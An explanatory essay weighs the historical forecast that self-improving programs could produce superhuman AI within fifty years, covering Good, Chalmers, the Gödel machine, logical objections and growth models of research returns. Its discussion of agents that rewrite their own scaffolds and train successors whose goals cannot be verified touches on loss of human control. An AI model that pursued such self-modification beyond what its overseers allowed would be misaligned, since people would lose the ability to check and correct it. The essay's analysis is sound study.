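# Could a program that writes and rewrites programs lead to machines far beyond human intelligence within fifty years?

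## What the forecast claims and where it came from

An intelligence explosion is a predicted process in which an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then builds a better one still, and the loop speeds up until machines far surpass humans in nearly all intellectual work. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. Mathematicians who knew the first machines proposed it as speculation, and later writers predicted when it would happen. By August 2026, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research, according to *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026).

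In its popular form the forecast runs roughly like this. Computers will equal the human brain in power. Somebody will then write a program that can write and rewrite programs, itself included, and that program will carry machines far past human intelligence, all within about fifty years. Put that way it sounds like one prediction, which a reader may take or leave. It contains at least four:

1. Computers reach the computing power of the human brain (the hardware claim).
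2. A program can do the work of programming and of AI research (the research claim).
3. Each improvement makes the next one easier, by enough to keep the loop going (the feedback claim).
4. All of this happens within fifty years (the deadline).

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A computer with as much computing power as a brain but no suitable program would calculate quickly without being intelligent. A program might do everything an AI researcher does and still find, as human researchers often do, that each advance takes more effort than the last. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, illustrates the point with a thought experiment in which humans can build a machine as intelligent as a human. That machine could, by assumption, build another of the same level, but it does not follow that either the human or the machine could keep improving itself without limit.

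Splitting the forecast into four claims also helps in estimating its odds. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, separate the arrival of human-level AI from the explosion that might follow, and they warn that a story made of many probable steps can be improbable as a whole. Someone who gives each of the four claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole forecast about 41 per cent.

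That sum is a little too simple, because the forecast does not depend equally on every claim. A program might be able to do AI research with much less computing power than a brain has, in which case the other claims could hold even if the hardware claim were false. Machines could also outpace people without any feedback. Hall estimates from Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of components on a chip, that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same unchanged software would work a thousand times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost.

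### From Turing to Vinge

The figure of fifty years goes back at least to Alan Turing, who used it for a much smaller prediction. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he expected that in about fifty years a computer with roughly 10^9 binary digits of storage could play the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. After five minutes, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly. Turing thought the hardware was already nearly good enough and that the main difficulty was programming. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, but he favoured the low end and believed that the higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of it.

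Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He calculated that sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would write some 1.1 billion digits, about what he thought the game required, if they threw nothing away. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote, and he proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's mind would need little built-in mechanism. An experimenter would try one such "child machine", see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution but expected it to be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a way to fix it. Hall suspects that a billion bits was too low a figure, and estimates that teaching the child machine would take less than 1 per cent of the sixty programmers' labour.

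In this scheme a human does the improving, but Turing also wrote that a machine could, in the near future, modify its own programs after observing the results of its behaviour. He compared ideas in a mind to neutrons in an atomic pile. If the pile is below a critical size, the disturbance from one neutron dies away, but above that size it grows until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in this sense, which is an early form of the feedback claim. He left the question open and admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. A year later he was more confident. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, quotes him as thinking it probable that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

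According to Hall, the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, listed self-improvement among seven problems to study. The proposal added that some schemes for it already existed.

The statistician I. J. Good turned the idea into an argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He started with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought people could probably build the equivalent of a baby at many times the expense, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, and science would then advance much faster than ever before. His guess for the date was 1978. He conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely.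 An editor of the volume added a caution that still applies: some scientific problems may be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

Three years later, Good (1965) published the version that later writers quote, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

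Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine does imply that it could design better machines, but his forecast needed two further steps, and he argued for neither. The first is that an ultraintelligent machine can be built. He thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost, but he gave no reason for the figure. His definition also assumes that the machine would surpass AI researchers at AI research, since it has to surpass everybody at everything. The second step is that better machines would lead to an explosion. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Each machine is better than the one that designed it, but none is ever more than 20 points above the first. Whether real gains would shrink in this way is a factual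 question about AI research, and Good had no evidence on it. He openly described his conclusions as primarily his own opinions, including his view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

In September 1966, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, wrote that a self-improving program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. These conditions are more useful than Good's definition, because a researcher can check an existing program against them. Minsky did so and found that the programs of his day fell short and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. He saw no inherent reason why a machine should not do better,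 and expected "a rapid evolutionary process" once one did. The lack of an inherent obstacle is a reason to think such a machine possible, but the passage gives no other reason to expect the process to be rapid.

Minsky gave no date. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes him as saying that it was hard to tell how close the threshold was. It also cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who believed that automata below a critical size can build only poorer automata, while those above it can build more complex ones. Turing's comparison to an atomic pile also involves a threshold, and none of the three men could say where it lay.

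In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, observed that computer hardware had improved along a remarkably steady curve for decades, and on that basis expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected progress to go much faster after that, because the new minds would be driving it. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* summarizes his prediction that these minds would enhance themselves faster than the humans who created them could.

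Curves of hardware performance support the hardware claim, as do the estimates of the brain's computing power published by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but they don't show how to write the program. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit devoted mainly to the intelligence explosion, suspected that AI was primarily a software problem that would require new insight and that Moore's law would not solve. Believers in the intelligence explosion disagreed on this point, and a reader can accept Vinge's curve in full without having a date for the research claim.

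### Programs that write programs

Programs have written programs since the 1950s, so that ability alone is little evidence that machines will far exceed human intelligence. The forecast's plausibility depends largely on the kind of self-programming system involved.

The most basic program that writes programs is the compiler, which translates code written by a person into instructions a machine can run. An optimising compiler also makes the resulting program faster, and since a compiler is itself a program, an engineer can run it on its own code. Yampolskiy gives illustrative figures for repeating this, with a gain of perhaps 20 per cent the first time, 3 per cent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The gains stop because the faster compiler still has the same fixed set of optimisation techniques, so it finishes its work sooner but is no better at finding improvements.

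A second method, genetic programming, searches among random changes. The computer keeps a population of programs, randomly alters pieces of them, scores every variant on a test that a person has chosen, and breeds from the best. This can turn up solutions that no programmer thought of, but it also stalls. Hall finds a ceiling on the complexity that such a search can reach. If each line can be any of a hundred instructions, there are 10^20 possible ten-line programs and 10^40 possible twenty-line programs, so as programs get longer, random changes have very little chance of finding anything good.

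Language models propose informed changes rather than blind ones. They are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text and code, and they can write a program from a description in ordinary English. In 2007, Hall reported that research on automatic programming had languished since the early 1980s. He cited one computer scientist's explanation that a machine needs arbitrary knowledge of the real world to understand even a simple description of what a program should do. Language models get a good deal of that knowledge from their training text. On its own, though, a language model only responds to the request it is given. Writing code does not change its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine what it can do.

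Engineers surround the model with a scaffold, ordinary code that gives it tools, memory and instructions and calls it repeatedly until a task is finished. The model and its scaffold together make an agent. Because the scaffold is code and the model can write code, an agent can edit its own scaffold. This comes closest to the self-rewriting program described in the old forecasts.

Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that gets better at getting better. By his standard, a system that engineers a faster kind of memory might qualify, but one that only adds more of the kind it already has does not. Edits to a scaffold are harder to classify.

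### Editing the scaffold and training new weights

Suppose an agent repairs faulty software. Its scaffold passes a bug report to the model and submits the repair the model proposes. The model finds the right repair once in every three attempts for half of the bugs, and never for the other half. The agent therefore repairs about 17 per cent of all bugs.

Now the agent adds a few lines to its scaffold: run the software's tests on each repair, and if they fail, ask the model again, up to five times. If the attempts are independent and the tests catch every bad repair, the chance of success on a bug from the easier group rises from 1/3 to 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87 per cent. Across all bugs the agent's success rate goes from 17 to 43 per cent. That is a large gain for a minute's work. But more attempts can never take the rate past 50 per cent, because the model's chance on the harder group is still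 zero. (Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.)

Training new weights changes the chances themselves. It may let the model fix some of the harder bugs, and it also affects the model's other work, including how good its ideas are for the next edit to the scaffold. Training is slow and expensive. For a large model, it takes data, thousands of specialised chips and often months, in addition to the experiments researchers run beforehand to decide what to train and how.

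Good's idea of a machine that designs its successor fits training new weights much better than editing a scaffold. An agent can combine the two by writing the code for the next training run. Each round of improvement then produces new weights, and takes as long as the experiments and training take. When someone reports that a program has improved itself, it helps to know whether the weights or the scaffold changed.

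### When the fifty years end

The fifty-year deadline depends on when the forecast is made. Counted from Good's 1965 paper, it passed in 2015. Counted from the forecasts of around 2000, it falls in about 2050. That is close to the date in Kurzweil's 2005 book, which predicted the singularity by 2045, according to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*. The singularity is the popular name for the upheaval that an intelligence explosion would bring. For a forecast made in 2026, the deadline is 2076.

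| Forecaster | Year | Own date, and for what | Fifty years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | about 2000, for success in the imitation game | 2000 |
| Good | 1962 | 1978, for machines that design better machines | 2012 |
| Good | 1965 | before the end of the century, for an ultraintelligent machine | 2015 |
| Minsky | 1966 | none | 2016 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030, for greater-than-human intelligence | 2043 |
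| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045, for the singularity | 2055 |

Most of these forecasts allowed less than fifty years. Good allowed sixteen in 1962 and about thirty-five in 1965, and Vinge allowed at most thirty-seven. Turing allowed the full fifty, but only for a machine that could keep up a five-minute conversation. These forecasts are about different events, so a machine that passed Turing's test would not have shown that Good was right. Whether a fifty-year forecast comes true can also depend on when the fifty years start. An intelligence explosion in 2060 would be forty-five years too late counting from Good's 1965 paper and about ten years too late counting from the forecasts of around 2000, but well within fifty years from now.

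## Theoretical arguments for and against a self-improving program

Moving the start of the fifty years keeps the forecast open, but it is no reason to expect an intelligence explosion. The oldest reasons for expecting one are purely theoretical, and so are many of the objections. Some writers have tried to show that a machine better than people at designing machines would lead to better and better machines. Their critics have used theorems of logic, or claims about the nature of intelligence, to argue that no program could keep improving itself in this way.

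The argument that Good published in 1965 takes only a few lines. With its unstated steps written out, it runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine can design one that is better still, and the gains do not fade. (This premise carries the weight.)
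5. There will therefore be an intelligence explosion.

Good never stated the fourth premise. Without it, the argument is consistent with a machine that produces one excellent redesign and then nothing better.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejects it has to say where it fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse. He argues from three premises to the conclusion that there will be AI++:

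1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. (This premise carries the weight.)

Each of them holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using its ability to create others, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to create them.

To show that human-level AI is achievable, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster. He also argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. His step from AI to AI+ assumes that researchers will build AI with a method they can easily extend. If they reach human level through machine learning, for example, they can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain simulation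 is harder to extend, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

If the first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some amount δ, and every machine in the series can create a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, the series will reach AI++ after enough generations. The argument assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

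The outcome depends on whether the gains hold up from one generation to the next. Let AI++ mean a hundred times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example. Starting from human level, if each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th passes that mark. If the gains start at 10 per cent but halve each time, no generation ever gets more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Both series begin with the same improvement, so nobody can tell from one successful round of self-improvement which of them is under way.

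The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers pointed out that his definitions exclude such a series because every step must add at least δ. That answers the formal objection, but not whether people or machines could ever build a series that meets the definition. His evidence that they could is weak. In the original paper he compared Turing with an average person and argued that a relatively small difference in design ability had made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. But the computers Turing designed were far less intelligent than he was. The example shows that a small advantage in ability can lead to a very valuable design, but not that it leads to a more intelligent designer. Chalmers admitted that he had no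 knockdown argument, and he was a little disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

He also passed on a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone who has been taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people would expect that to happen. A teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. A defender of the intelligence explosion must explain why designing AI is different. One plausible answer is that an AI designer can change the machine itself, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already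 has.

Some critics doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise by 10 per cent. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only some ability for which an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the power to create systems with more of that ability. Programming ability is one of his candidates, and the obvious one for a self-programming system. But an explosion in programming ability would matter only if other abilities rose with it, since a program could become extraordinarily good at writing compilers and remain useless at medicine.

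Even if the argument is sound, it gives little support to the fifty-year deadline. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

### The Gödel machine

Chalmers argues that self-improving systems are likely without describing how one would work. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already specified a design mathematically. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose most famous proof uses a formula that refers to itself. The machine works like this:

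1. A programmer loads it with an initial program. One part of the program works on a task, such as controlling a robot, by any ordinary method. The other part searches for proofs.
2. The programmer also supplies axioms, which describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever is known about the environment, and the goal. The goal is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, with the cost of its own computing taken into account.
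3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program, together with attempted proofs about them.
4. It looks for a proof of one kind of statement: that switching to a given rewrite now would bring more expected reward than leaving the program as it is.
5. When it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. This can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

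In Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, leaving the program as it is includes continuing to search, which might find a better rewrite later. If a rewrite would make the robot 5 per cent more efficient but delete the proof searcher, the machine adopts it only if it can prove that the gain is worth more than everything the searcher would otherwise find. Schmidhuber therefore calls each switch globally optimal. The machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that rules out a larger one, as can happen with a method that accepts any improvement.

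The guarantee is relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial method of searching for proofs. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, a valid proof can favour a harmful rewrite. Schmidhuber also acknowledges that for some environments and goals the machine could never find the required proof, and would keep its initial program for ever. He says this should not worry anyone, since humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers adopt improvements without proof every day, by trying a new version and keeping it if it works better.

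Searching for proofs also takes a great deal of computing time. The time needed to find a proof by trying every possibility grows exponentially with the proof's length. If a proof can continue in ten ways at each line, there are 10^50 candidate proofs of fifty lines, and a computer that checked 10^18 of them a second would need about 3 × 10^24 years. Schmidhuber's machine instead tries out short programs that generate proofs, since a short program can sometimes print a very long proof. It divides its time among these programs by a method called universal search. In the simplest version, each extra bit of length halves a program's share, so a program of 100 bits, about as long as a dozen characters of text, gets roughly one part in 10^30 of the time. The method is optimal only if one ignores constant factors, which can be as large as 10^30. The machine could in principle speed up its own search,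 but only after the slow search had found a proof that the change was worthwhile.

The axioms are a further difficulty. A machine might well prove that a faster sorting routine gives the same results as the old one. To prove that a newly trained neural network would repair more software faults than the present one, the machine would need axioms about the faults programmers will make, and nobody knows how to write those. A Gödel machine therefore looks better suited to the work of an optimising compiler than to AI research. In his reply to the commentaries, Chalmers said it gave him pause that implementations lagged so far behind the theory.

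Yampolskiy, in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software*, contrasts proof search with a second approach, in which a system with some scientific competence engineers its own replacement and tests it. Language-model agents such as the Darwin Gödel Machine take this second approach, testing their rewrites instead of proving them useful. The difference matters for the objections from logic, most of which concern what a system can prove.

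### No general test for better code

In 1936 Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted. The checker would therefore be wrong about at least one program. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every property of what programs compute, except trivial properties that all programs have or none has. So no program can always determine correctly whether arbitrary code is, say, a better AI researcher than the code now running.

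Yampolskiy uses Rice's theorem as an objection to searching blindly through all possible programs, but he grants that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem. The theorem rules out a test that is right about every program, but it doesn't prevent anyone from showing that one particular program is better than another. A time limit weakens the objection further. An agent could run its old and new versions on the same thousand software faults, stopping each attempt after ten minutes. This would take at most two weeks on a single machine and would show which version repaired more faults, or that they tied. The result wouldn't guarantee that the winner would do better on other faults.

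Without that guarantee, an agent will sometimes make itself worse, but it can keep improving without proof as long as the good edits outweigh the bad. For example, if 70 per cent of the edits that pass its test improve it by 2 per cent and the other 30 per cent make it worse by the same amount, it still gains about 0.8 per cent per edit on average.

Yampolskiy's worries about testing are more practical and harder to dismiss. An edit that improves a system's chess may harm its poker, and somebody has to decide whether that counts as progress. Nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above human level. Faults too small to notice can build up over generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its own successors. If an edit damages the test, the agent can't tell good edits from bad ones, and the calculation in the previous paragraph no longer holds.

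### Löb's theorem

A machine that requires proof faces a subtler problem when replacing the part of itself that does the reasoning. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving proofs. The logician Martin Löb showed that if a system rich enough for arithmetic can prove the sentence "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. So if the system could prove this sentence when P is "0 = 1", it could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own reliability even in this one case.

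A machine that acts only on proofs may have to decide whether to approve a successor that uses the same axioms. One way to approve it in advance would be to prove that everything the successor proves will be true, but Löb's theorem rules this out. Yampolskiy lists the theorem among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement because a system needs some way to verify that modified versions of itself will keep to its original goal.

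The obstacle can be avoided in several ways, each with a drawback. The machine can leave its axioms alone and improve everything else, including the speed of its proof search. It can check its successor's proofs one by one instead of trusting them all in advance, which takes longer. Or a designer can start with a very strong system and let each generation use a slightly weaker one that its predecessor can prove sound. A system with a hundred such layers could approve a hundred successors in turn, about twice the 49 generations in the earlier calculation. The last option is to rely on testing and experience instead of proof. Mathematicians already do something similar when they trust their axioms without being able to prove from them that they are consistent.

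Löb's theorem therefore rules out one kind of guarantee, but not improvement itself. This matters most to people who want to be certain that a long line of successors will keep the first machine's goals, because testing gives much weaker assurance than proof.

Yampolskiy also describes a "procrastination paradox", in which a machine may put off a change for ever because making it later is always just as good as making it now. The paradox depends on the machine losing nothing by waiting. It would lose reward if a better program earned more every day, as it could in Schmidhuber's set-up.

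### Can a program write one more complex than itself?

People often assume that nothing can create something more complex than itself, and a similar theorem holds for programs. The algorithmic complexity of a program is the length of the shortest program that would print it. If a program prints a successor without taking in any outside information, running the original is one way to print the successor, so the successor's complexity can exceed the original's by at most a small constant. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that complexity grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of generations. For example, reproducing the millionth generation requires only the first program and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. Yampolskiy concludes that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

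But algorithmic complexity is a poor measure of ability. A gigabyte of random digits has enormous complexity and can't do anything. A short program that contains the rules of chess and a method of learning can play against itself millions of times and become far stronger, while its algorithmic complexity hardly changes. Its improvement comes from a great deal of computing, which the measure ignores. The theorem also applies only to a program that receives no outside information. A system that reads books, runs experiments or takes measurements can become as complex as the information it takes in.

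Yampolskiy offers a proof that a program can't gain the ability to solve new problems by rewriting itself. Suppose a program can't solve some problem. If it rewrote itself and then solved the problem, the rewriting would be part of its solution, so it could have solved the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. The proof uses "can't solve" to mean both "can't solve now" and "can never solve, even by rewriting itself." A person who knows no Russian in January may speak it by December, and it would be odd to conclude that she could speak it all along or that she had learned nothing. The forecast is about what machines will be able to do by a certain date, and the proof doesn't settle that, even though everything a program will ever achieve may be implicit in its first version.

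The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued against Chalmers that ordinary computers can never create a machine that computes something no ordinary computer can. Chalmers replied that superintelligence doesn't require such a machine. If human thought is computable, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all fall within the same class of computing power, and there is no reason to think Einstein was near the limit of intelligence possible within it.

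Others have argued that a system must fully understand itself before it can improve itself. Yampolskiy notes that a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, and suggests that a system may become harder to understand at least as fast as it becomes more intelligent. This would be a serious obstacle if machines had to understand their whole design to improve it, but machine learning doesn't require that. Engineers regularly train better neural networks without understanding in detail how the previous ones worked, and an AI system could do the same.

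None of these results shows that a program can't improve a great deal. Physics limits computation, and some problems have no solution at any level of intelligence. But Yampolskiy, who collected many of the objections, concedes that present systems are probably very far from the limits. A program that stopped improving when it reached them could still look like superintelligence to people today.

### The bootstrap fallacy

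Even if logic doesn't forbid sustained self-improvement, the failure of past attempts still needs explaining. For decades AI researchers tried to build learning systems that could keep improving themselves, and each system stopped improving at a disappointing level. By the time of Hall's analysis in 2007, many in the field dismissed the hope as the "bootstrap fallacy". The best-known cases were AM and Eurisko, both written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM looked for interesting mathematical concepts, and Eurisko also looked for better rules for finding them. Both did well at first and then stalled.

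Hall asks whether there is a level of ability, which he calls universality, at which a learning system can improve itself without limit. He gives several reasons for doubt besides the failed programs. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build an artificial chimpanzee, and individual humans don't improve exponentially. Also, any system that learns quickly has to make strong assumptions about what it will find, which stop it from learning things that don't fit them. A system with weak assumptions can learn anything in principle, but too slowly to be useful.

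Against this, Hall argues that by the same reasoning evolution should have stalled, as Lenat's programs did. As organisms became more complex, the number of possible changes grew enormously, so a blind search should have got no further than single-celled life. Since evolution did get further, he infers that it has some way of keeping the search manageable, which programmers might discover and copy. Hall draws another analogy from von Neumann's work on the "complexity barrier". Living cells copy themselves all the time, although the fact that no factory can make a complete copy of itself might suggest that self-reproduction is impossible.

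Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example of a self-improving system. Individual scientists have limited memories, become set in their ways and eventually die, but he sees no limit to what science as a whole can learn. When one scientist's assumptions are wrong, somebody else's may be right. If people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, so Hall concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible.

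Scientific progress is good evidence that a community can go on learning for a very long time. It is weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because scientists' brains stayed much the same while their numbers and budgets grew. Science shows knowledge building on knowledge, whereas the proportionality thesis is about designers creating more able designers. Hall expected a slower takeoff than other writers did. He thought that machines would have to reach the level of research scientists and form a community before the feedback could begin. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That part of his case for delay has weakened, because language models have turned out to be rather good at programming.

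### Environment and culture

In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive for long. A gifted person who grows up without language or books achieves little that anyone would call intelligent. No individual has designed anything more intelligent than a human, and if people ever do, it will be as a civilisation, with tools and knowledge accumulated over thousands of years. Chollet concluded that if a machine improved only its own "brain", other factors would soon limit its progress.

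Chalmers had already answered other critics who made similar points about embodiment and culture. He argued that if intelligence needs a body and a society, engineers can give AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. They could also simulate the surroundings along with the brain, though this would take more computing. A more practical reply is that language models are trained on text that contains a large part of the culture Chollet considered essential, and thousands of copies of a model can work together.

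These replies address the claim that an isolated machine can't be very intelligent, but they do less to answer Chollet's point about what holds progress back. A thousand copies of an AI researcher would still have to wait for their experiments to finish, and a machine would have to observe the world to learn anything new about it. These delays would slow an intelligence explosion but not necessarily prevent one.

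Chollet and Hall also disagree about how fast science has progressed. Hall sees exponential improvement driven by positive feedback, while Chollet sees roughly steady progress despite rapidly growing resources and better tools. Each can find some support, because the rate depends on what one counts. The number of published papers may grow exponentially while major discoveries arrive at a steady rate. In Chollet's view, science is already a self-improving system, but its feedback is only strong enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

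### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) applies the same doubt about growth to the published defences of the intelligence explosion. He argues that scientifically implausible assumptions about growth underlie the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He also argues that neither Chalmers nor the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book on superintelligence, has overcome the case for scepticism.

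His criticism of Chalmers is largely fair. The proportionality thesis is an assumption about growth, and Chalmers supports it mainly with intuitions and the comparison between Turing and an average person. Defenders can reply that Chalmers requires the thesis to hold only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence, so gains that fade later would not refute him. Chalmers also notes that a limited rise in intelligence, combined with a large rise in speed, would have at least some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

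How plausible the required growth is depends partly on the deadline. If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. To fit them into a single year, machines would have to design, train and test a successor about once a week. Over fifty years they would need roughly one new generation a year, which is an ordinary pace for a software company. But it is doubtful whether the 49th gain could be as large as the first. Researchers usually make the easy discoveries early, and the 49th generation of machines would have to find improvements that the previous 48 had missed. Those later machines would also be far more capable than the first ones. Whether their extra ability would make up for the extra difficulty depends on the returns to research, which cannot be derived from a definition of intelligence or a theorem about programs.

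## Models of whether improvement speeds up or fades

Researchers who model whether growing ability will outpace the growing difficulty of further improvement summarize most of the problem in one number, the returns to research, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Software is twice as efficient if it does the same work with half the computing.

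In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy model to show how improvement can speed up or fade. A computer runs one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of ideas double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress is fading. If instead the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 months and so on, and an endless series of them fits into eight months.

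Discoveries get harder in both versions. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last, because each doubling also lets the computer run twice as many researchers.

### The basic model

Let A be software efficiency and R cumulative research effort, with both equal to 1 at the start. Three steps lead to the result:

1. By the definition of r, A = R^r. To double A, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r).
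2. Suppose AI does all the research and the hardware is fixed. Twice the efficiency lets the hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort accumulates at a rate proportional to A.
3. From one doubling to the next, the research required grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the speed of research grows by a factor of 2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

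When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. Eth and Davidson estimate, very roughly, that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling every six months, so six months is a reasonable first doubling time for an example.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | about 27 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |

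At r = 1.2, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the doubling times in months, 6 + 5.3 + 4.8 + ..., add up to about 55. After t months, efficiency is (55/(55 − t))^6 times its starting value, a formula that divides by zero at 55 months.

Nothing physical can become infinitely efficient, so one of the model's assumptions must fail by the date at which it reaches infinity. For the 60th doubling, for instance, the AI researchers would have to think of an improvement, test it and put it to use in less than five hours. The model also treats r as a constant, but Eth and Davidson point out that r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. If the best possible software were a thousand times as efficient as the first AI researchers, the r = 1.2 case would reach that limit in about three years and stop. The sensible question about an explosion is therefore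 how many doublings occur before r drops below 1.

Software can improve greatly even if progress fades. At r = 0.7, efficiency would still rise about 4,000-fold in fifty years on the original hardware. The first doubling may also take much less than the six months assumed here. Eth and Davidson expect that fully automated research would begin with the equivalent of a very large number of human researchers, and that efficiency might then double in a month or two. With a first doubling of one month and r = 0.7, they calculate a gain of about 30-fold in a bit under a year, followed by much slower growth. The value of r therefore matters less to whether machines will improve enormously within fifty years than to whether there will be an explosion.

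In the toy model, however, greater efficiency means more researchers of the same quality, which is not quite the same as greater intelligence. Four thousand times as many average scientists would get a lot done, but they might never have the ideas that a much better scientist would have.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe AI doing all of its own research, so estimates of r come from human research. Researchers calculate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort that went into it. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, did this for computer vision between 2012 and 2022. It measured efficiency by the computing needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance, and effort by the number of researchers in the field. According to Eth and Davidson, Epoch AI's median estimate of r was 1.4, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.8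 and 2.4.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
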